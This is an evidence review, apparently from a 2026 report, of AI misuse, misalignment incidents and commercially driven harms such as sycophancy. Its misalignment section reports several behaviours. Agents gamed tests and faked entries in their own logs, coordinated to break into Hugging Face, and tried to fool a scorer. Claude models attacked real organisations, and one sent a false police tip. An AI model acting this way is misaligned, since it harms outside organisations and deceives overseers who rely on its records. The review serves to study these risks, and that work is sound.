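The best-documented of the newer cases involves a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude from choosing targets through to sorting stolen data. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence.

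Outsiders can check part of this. Microsoft had published its own account in July 2026 of one of the group's methods, an attack on guests using hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic also released technical traces, such as malware names, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Outsiders can use this evidence to confirm that attacks took place, but not how much of the work Claude did, because the transcripts belong to Anthropic, which published only a selection.

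That gap has drawn criticism. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user's complaint that the company's claims cannot be verified and that the media repeat them without question. Anthropic also has money at stake, since it was planning to sell shares to the public when it published, as the American radio station WDBO noted. Reporting crimes committed with its own product presents the product as powerful and the company as watchful, though it is an unusual way to advertise. The traces that others can check make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the cases, but it is harder to rule out that it exaggerated AI's role in them.

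There is no good figure for how common AI misuse is. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the percentage doesn't measure what share of attacks involve AI. The September case studies are even less representative, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had seen.

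Anthropic tries to estimate marginal risk, or "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks at speed, scale and depth. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, a single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

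That is a reasonable judgement, but it is not a measurement, because nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. The Russian group was presumably capable already. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, a weakness that long predates AI. (Attacks that AI agents begin on their own, like the one on Hugging Face, are misalignment rather than misuse.)

### Biological and chemical weapons

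There is no publicly known biological or chemical attack carried out with AI's help. The closest case is an alleged murder plot in Brazil, apparently involving the poison ricin. According to *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik* (Barić, 2026), ChatGPT's safety system flagged a man's plan to kill his eight-year-old son, the alert reached the FBI, and police arrested him. The boy was unharmed. Using a chatbot to plan a crime can evidently lead to detection as well as provide help.

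Plenty of people are willing to ask chatbots for help with violence. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters used chatbots. Whether such a person could make a biological weapon depends on how much AI helps a beginner, and researchers have run proper comparisons to measure this.

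Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and in using AI. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

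Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

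Results are very different for biology work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting around the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the benefit could grow as people learn to use AI well.

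The two studies are compatible. AI is good at supplying knowledge, but a beginner in a laboratory also needs manual skill and has to notice when something has gone wrong. In GRADE's terms, correct answers are a surrogate outcome, and here they seem to be a poor guide to success in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise finds stronger evidence that AI helps with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, though most had little practical experience. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped, but they could test this on only one task. Neither of the two studies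 covered chemical weapons. Both used models from around mid-2025, so they are indirect evidence about the much stronger models available now.

Anthropic's biology cases concern trained scientists. In May 2026 its safety filter blocked a grant application for work at a military research institute that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the service behind them was back within days. The other four cases involved bird flu, venoms, toxins and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Such research can help develop vaccines and medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic does not claim that anyone intended harm, and it describes its help in the bird flu case as mainly clerical. Since misuse requires an intention to harm, these are suspicious cases rather than confirmed misuse. Anthropic presents them as evidence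 of determined efforts to get round its controls, not of an imminent biological threat. It also withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can check little of its account.

The apparent marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an already available rival. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with one of the two models. The results were not statistically significant. Such a comparison suits a developer deciding whether one more release would add risk, but it can miss risk that builds up gradually over many releases. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by a tenth over the previous one, ten releases would multiply it by 2.6, and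 a small trial would probably not detect the increase from any single release.

### An old crime with a new tool

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this evidence and still doubt that it amounts to a new danger. Fraud, blackmail and hacking are old crimes, and AI may have only replaced the tools that criminals used before. The FBI notes that people have manipulated video and audio in similar ways "for decades". If a swindler would have defrauded the same victim with a hand-written script, AI added no harm in that case, however large a part it played in the crime.

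The usual reply is that people commit more of a crime when it costs less. The dating network's personas sent roughly 169,000 messages a day. A worker sending one a minute for eight hours would send 480, so the same output would take about 350 people a day. The network would have to find, house, and pay or coerce those people, and any of them might go to the police. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal used the same method against about thirty AI companies in four days.

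This reply is strong where labour or skill limited the crime. It holds for conversational fraud and probably for less sophisticated hacking. It also holds for sexual images, since a teenager who could never have edited a convincing fake can now generate one. It is weaker where something else sets the limit. A fraudster still needs a way to receive and hide the money, and AI does little to help with that. In biology, the laboratory trial suggests that hands-on skill remains a serious obstacle for beginners.

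The reply also implies that total harm should rise, but official figures do not yet show a rise that can be traced to AI. This supports the sceptics on fraud, but it is weaker evidence on hacking, where the figures could hardly reflect AI's effect even if it were large.

### Ratings on the evidence-and-agreement grid

For each kind of misuse it helps to rate two claims separately: that it happens, and that AI adds substantially to the harm.

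| Kind of misuse | It happens | AI adds substantially to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Robust evidence, high agreement | Limited evidence, medium agreement |
| Sexual images without consent | Robust evidence, high agreement | Medium evidence, high agreement |
| Cyberattacks | Medium evidence, high agreement | Limited evidence, medium agreement |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No known attack | Limited evidence, low agreement |

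Fraud is rated high for occurrence because police complaints, prosecutions and developers' records all indicate that it occurs. Evidence on what AI adds to fraud is limited because the FBI has only one year of separate figures for AI-related cases, and those figures depend on what victims noticed.

Sexual images rate higher on AI's contribution because the fake image the tool makes is itself the harm, although other software could sometimes have produced it. The main uncertainty is how common these images are.

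The evidence that people use AI in cyberattacks is medium rather than robust, because much of it comes from AI developers and outsiders can confirm the intrusions more easily than AI's role in them. No one has published a controlled comparison of real attackers with and without AI.

The biological rating is low even though its studies are the best designed of the four. The randomised trials are few, they tested models that are now out of date, and their results differ between computer-based tasks and laboratory work. Experts who think knowledge is the main obstacle to a weapon will worry about the fourfold gain on computer-based tasks, while those who think the main obstacle is laboratory skill will point to the laboratory results of 5.2% and 6.6%. Under the IPCC's rules, a rating this low is too weak to support a probability.

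## Misalignment: what has been seen in tests and in real use

Most of the evidence on misaligned behaviour comes from AI developers and the organisations that test their models. Victims of misuse can complain to the police, but misaligned behaviour often leaves only a log of what the model did, usually held by the company that ran it. Much of the evidence still consists of test findings, but since July 2026 it has also included break-ins at real companies.

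### How a test is built

In a typical test, the designers give a model a task, the tools to do it, and a closed-off computer environment to work in. They leave open a way to misbehave, such as a forbidden shortcut, but don't tell the model to use it. They then run the test many times and count how often the model misbehaves.

Many of these tests concern cybersecurity. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", to prove it got in. The rules may allow only one route, and a model that gets the flag another way scores the point without showing the skill the test measures.

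Researchers also have to decide which runs count as misbehaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls it cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. To label large numbers of runs, the institute uses a second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning and actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared its labels with cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, searched old test records for cheating and similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute measure of how any model behaves.

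Both bodies did find cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that some models broke rules they had recognised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but still carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview treated such actions as acceptable exceptions.

Other tests set up a conflict on purpose. For example, a model might read in a fictional company's emails that the company plans to replace it, and find material it could use to blackmail the manager responsible. Anthropic found leading models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In later case studies, it looked for less dramatic failures, such as altering records or hiding a change to code. Tests like these can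 show that a behaviour is possible, but the designers look for circumstances that bring it out, so the rate they find is a poor guide to how often it happens elsewhere.

Models from the same developer can have sharply different rates of harmful behaviour in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, includes tests of destructive behaviour in coding work. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40% to 48% of the time. Ordinary work seldom begins that way, so these figures don't show how often either model behaves destructively in everyday use.

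### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

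OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a piece of software to capture a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be beaten in the specified way, which they had not intended. An agent with one of those targets could pass only by cheating. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of an unreleased research model. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but was running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

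The apparent motive was to find out how the test would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out what the flags should be, so they hardly needed to steal answers. But in their written reasoning before acting, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the approved way. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it operated. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

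Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one agent issued roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active.

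At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials. Judging by their reasoning, the agents meant to deceive the scorer, not the people at OpenAI. This still goes beyond METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from before the break-in. In 25 of its cases, an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, but no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs.

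The agents downloaded private datasets and obtained login credentials for live systems. They also reached several private database records and private code repositories, whose contents they shared on the board. Hugging Face was not the only victim, because the agents had also taken over a computing environment that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The investigation did not cover how far the compromise went, so it gives no estimate of the cost. (California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November.)

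Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which left out a later intrusion into its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from their account. They took no payment, but they say they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American air-crash investigators.

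There was far too much text for three people to read, so much of the analysis was done by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The three noticed no lies in its work but aren't confident that they would have caught any. The finer details, such as the percentages for tampering, are therefore less certain than the main facts. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face have confirmed that the break-in took place.

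### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

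| Model | What it did | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library | The software ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into its infrastructure |
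| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and attacked one | Broke into one company's application |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following the exercise's instructions in what they had been told was a simulation. That description best fits the internal research model, which stopped after concluding that its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 least well, because in all four of its runs the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 falls between the two, because it noted in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the environment was fake, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

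Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. A separate case came from the British institute's tests of Mythos 5, in which the model was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

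These were all tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) also covers cases involving form-filling and data collection. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data or web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins.

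In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms. The model sent a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

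The form was submitted on 18 July. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October, then found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. No investigator acted on the tip, so it is a near miss rather than an observed harm. A more plausible message might have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person.

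### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1970s, several research teams tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, and admirers took this to mean she had invented a new word. She might have been naming the water and the bird separately. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from the teachers.

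Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unwanted goals, was repeating these mistakes. They object that it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, uses contrived prompts, and reads human motives into a model's outputs. The paper predates all of the 2026 findings, which vary in how well they address these criticisms.

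The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal hardly applies to tests that report rates over many runs. The Hugging Face attack was a single event, but the transcripts of more than a thousand agents are much better evidence than one odd reply from a chatbot. Still, the transcripts are not independent observations, because the agents read one another's messages and nearly all were copies of the same model. The 90% participation rate is therefore weak evidence of what other agents would do in other circumstances. The complaint applies fully to Anthropic's October cases. They have no reported rate, and Anthropic withheld details to protect the organisations involved. It also applies to the police tip, which came from one run of one model.

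The complaint about control conditions is harder to answer. Running two models through the same tests, as Anthropic did for destructive behaviour, shows that they differ but not what leads either of them to misbehave. Finding the cause would require changing one feature of a scenario at a time, for instance by giving the model an easier safe way to finish the task. The break-ins had no control condition, so although we know they happened, it is hard to say why. Wijk and colleagues think the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Giving the same model only solvable tasks would test that, but they could not run the model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

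Critics can fairly call the blackmail scenarios contrived, as well as the tests in which researchers supply the start of the model's response. That criticism applies less clearly to the Hugging Face case. Nobody prompted the agents to attack an outside company, and their instructions allowed only one kind of solution. But the setup was unusual, since few customers run tens of thousands of hacking agents with the safety filters off and up to 40% of the tasks impossible. Claude's break-ins also depended on an unusual setting, and Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

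Contrived tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not caught, and it paused access while it developed new tests. Rates measured in artificial settings may therefore be too high or too low.

The warning about human motives still applies to nearly everything here. "Cheating", "deception" and helping "peers" are all terms for human conduct. Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives mainly from their written reasoning, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically when summarising it. Training is a plainer explanation for some of what looks like loyalty, since an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The aim of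 completing a form is enough to explain the false police tip. The motive makes no difference to the companies whose data the agents took, but it matters for prediction, because a model that has learned to chase scores will cause trouble in different places from one that is trying to escape human control. Anthropic reported no sign, in its first three incidents, of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

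### How common it is outside the tests

Anthropic's models can look almost perfectly safe or alarmingly unsafe depending on the denominator. Anthropic's initial search examined 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and six of these were break-in runs, or about one in 23,500. That figure leaves out a further set of runs that the search missed. In one hacking challenge with internet access switched on, the figure was nine runs out of 43, or 21%. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

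Anthropic then searched much more widely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, in which a first filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the four known break-ins and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in Anthropic's records up to September. The finding doesn't cover less severe misbehaviour, and because the search relied on Claude to judge Claude, it could miss the same problems that Claude does.

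*Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives some figures for lesser misbehaviour from routine monitoring: Claude Mythos Preview got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response were independent, a task of 500 responses would have about a 5% chance of at least one circumvention. Anyone who uses agents all day could therefore become familiar with a behaviour that is very rare per response. The reported rates also exclude any misbehaviour that the monitoring missed.

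### An outside review of Anthropic's risk claim

Developers also claim more broadly that misalignment in their current models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight smaller claims. It argues, for example, that the company's models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is small, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern safeguards, which the company expects to prevent much of the remaining harm.

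METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

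In the IPCC's terms, that is a low likelihood held with limited confidence. It is also a judgement about particular models at a particular time. If the risk is judged low because the models lack certain abilities, that judgement becomes less reassuring as they grow more capable, even if their behaviour stays the same.

The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say the company required no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during its checks. They published criticism, which suggests the veto did not make them timid, though it could still discourage a harsher reviewer.

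### Ratings for misalignment

| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour occurs | Robust evidence, high agreement |
| It is common in ordinary use | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| It has caused serious harm | Medium evidence, medium agreement |

The first rating draws on tests by developers, METR and two government bodies, and on real incidents. A reader who rejects every blackmail experiment as contrived can still accept the rating because of the Hugging Face attack.

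Whether misalignment is common depends on the model, the task and what is counted, and there is no agreed way to combine these. The Decoder reported that every leading model the British institute tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, but it is unknown how often ordinary work presents a similar opportunity.

In the last rating, "serious" means a break-in that exposes an outside organisation's private data or credentials. The Hugging Face incident clearly meets that standard, and at least two of Anthropic's incidents do if they count as misalignment, which Anthropic partly disputes. The evidence is rated medium because the developers control most of the records and have published little about costs. None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so they would not support the claim if "serious" meant loss of life.

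## Harms that follow from commercial incentives

Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people spend longer on their apps. Time spent is easy to measure, and engineers can judge each change to an app by whether it increases that time. Up to a point, time spent also reflects what users want, since people tend to leave an app that bores them. But an hour that a teenager spends lying awake scrolling counts as much as an hour that an adult spends enjoying cookery videos. If a company keeps trying to increase time spent, it will eventually harm its users, even though nobody there wants to.

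AI developers face similar pressures. They gain from frequent chatbot use, from users approving of the answers, and from releasing a model before their rivals do, though none of these requires serving users well.

It is hard to prove that an incentive caused a particular harm, because error or ignorance could have produced the same result. A company whose chatbot flatters people may be profiting from the flattery, or it may not know how to stop it. The flattery is about as likely either way, so it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Three kinds of evidence are more useful:

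- **Internal documents.** These count for most if they show that staff knew about a harm and the company carried on because it paid. A memo about wanting to grow proves little, because nearly every company wants to grow.
- **Comparisons between developers.** If the incentive is the cause, organisations that don't earn money from the behaviour should show less of it.
- **A change in the incentive.** If a fine or a new business model makes the behaviour unprofitable, it should become less common.

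Even then, it takes separate evidence to show that the behaviour hurt anyone. Much of the available evidence comes from courts, where a complaint contains only one side's allegations. In an American civil case, a verdict for the plaintiff means that jurors heard both sides and found the claim more likely true than not, but the claim usually concerns one person. Neither a complaint nor a verdict shows how common the harm is, so a study is needed to estimate that.

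### Chatbots that flatter

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

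OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model update went wrong. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said before the release that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

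This account is the closest thing to an internal document in the case, though OpenAI wrote it for the public. It supports the incentive explanation, because OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts. It also supports ignorance as an explanation, because the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the new ratings signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

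If approval were the main cause of sycophancy in general, models should become sycophantic mostly during the stage of training that uses people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

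Two of the three models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that doesn't depend on keeping people chatting. The finished versions of both still agreed with the user's stated opinion about 93% of the time in one test. Sycophancy can evidently arise without a commercial motive, but the comparison is imperfect because Tülu 3 builds on a model from Meta, and developers often take example answers from existing models, which may have become sycophantic through commercial training. Commercial incentives could also affect how hard a company later works to remove sycophancy.

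*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, which has an interest in the answer, examines the preferences themselves. In three collections of human judgements, people favoured the more agreeable of two answers only slightly, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often most strongly where agreement was appropriate. The exception was Chatbot Arena, a site where ordinary users vote on answers. When a user there made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim, the margin rose to 23.4 points. In a collection designed to study people's differing values, the margin for such claims was slightly negative. Votes on Chatbot Arena resemble ChatGPT's thumbs-up more than the other two collections do, so OpenAI's explanation of its own failure is more plausible than it would seem from the averages.

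Other commercially attractive features have a similar effect. Profiles and memory make an assistant more useful and presumably harder to leave, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. They also cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. That matters most for companion apps, since warmth is a large part of what they sell.

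In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the best evidence against a race between companies to make chatbots more flattering. They gave 1,500 people choices about matters such as investing or giving away money, and let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Even so, people with opposite inclinations ended up closer together than those who had no chatbot, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 experts asked beforehand, 82% had predicted the opposite.

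Participants also found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found no rise in sycophancy over time. Both results count against the idea that customers reward companies for ever more flattery, though the current amount may already be what sells best.

### Delusion, suicide and the missing rate

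An experiment on investment choices has little bearing on the worst alleged harms. Yang and colleagues cite lawsuits against OpenAI over harms that include reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. The suit over the teenager's suicide alleges that ChatGPT guided the teenager (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). In June 2026, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that OpenAI knowingly marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

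Those warnings are only an allegation for now, but if Florida can produce them, they would be strong evidence that the company knew. It is also uncertain whether the chatbot caused the deaths, because people who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot were often already in danger. Chat logs can show whether the chatbot encouraged the person or tried to get them help, but not what would have happened without it.

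In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures measure how common such signs are among all weekly users, but not how many people ChatGPT harmed.

ChatGPT has since reached a billion weekly users, and 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million people. A random sample of 1,500 users would include about two of them, so an experiment the size of Conlon and Schwardmann's could find that chatbots are harmless on average and fail to detect serious harm to this group.

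### Apps designed to hold attention

Courts have gone further with social media than with chatbots. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11 and later developed depression and body dysmorphia. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and Meta is to pay 70% of the total.

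The jury saw the kind of evidence that is missing from the sycophancy case. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one Meta document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. These documents make it hard for Meta to claim it didn't know children were using the app. They are weaker evidence that the company knew it was making children ill, although Kaley's lawyers argued that other documents proved this. Plaintiffs' lawyers also select the most damaging pages from a very large number of documents.

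The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her illness, not whether the apps were its only cause. The companies pointed to medical records indicating abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". A jury can weigh this evidence for one person, but its verdict doesn't show how many other users the apps have harmed.

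This case is only partly about AI. AI systems choose what appears in a feed, but Kaley's lawyers challenged the whole design, including endless scrolling, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. The verdict is better evidence about what companies do when they earn money from attention than about the harm done by recommendation algorithms.

A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Thousands of similar suits are pending, but the next test cases produced no verdicts. In July a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other companies had settled with him (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026).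 Meta settled with two other teenagers in October, and Snap, the last defendant in their case, settled during the trial (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). A company may settle because its defence is weak or because a trial is expensive, so a settlement is poor evidence for or against harm.

A change in the incentive may provide the most informative result. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state and territory a total of up to $18 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. A $6 million award means little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but $18 billion is 3,000 times as much. If teenagers' compulsive use then falls more on Instagram and Facebook than on apps that didn't make the changes, that would be better evidence about cause than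 any single trial can provide.

### Speed, rivals and the California suit

Flattery and compulsive scrolling affect a company's own users, who can at least leave. Careless testing can harm outsiders. A developer that spends an extra month securing its test systems pays for the delay, but much of the benefit goes to companies that would otherwise have been hacked. The delay costs the developer more if its rivals don't wait.

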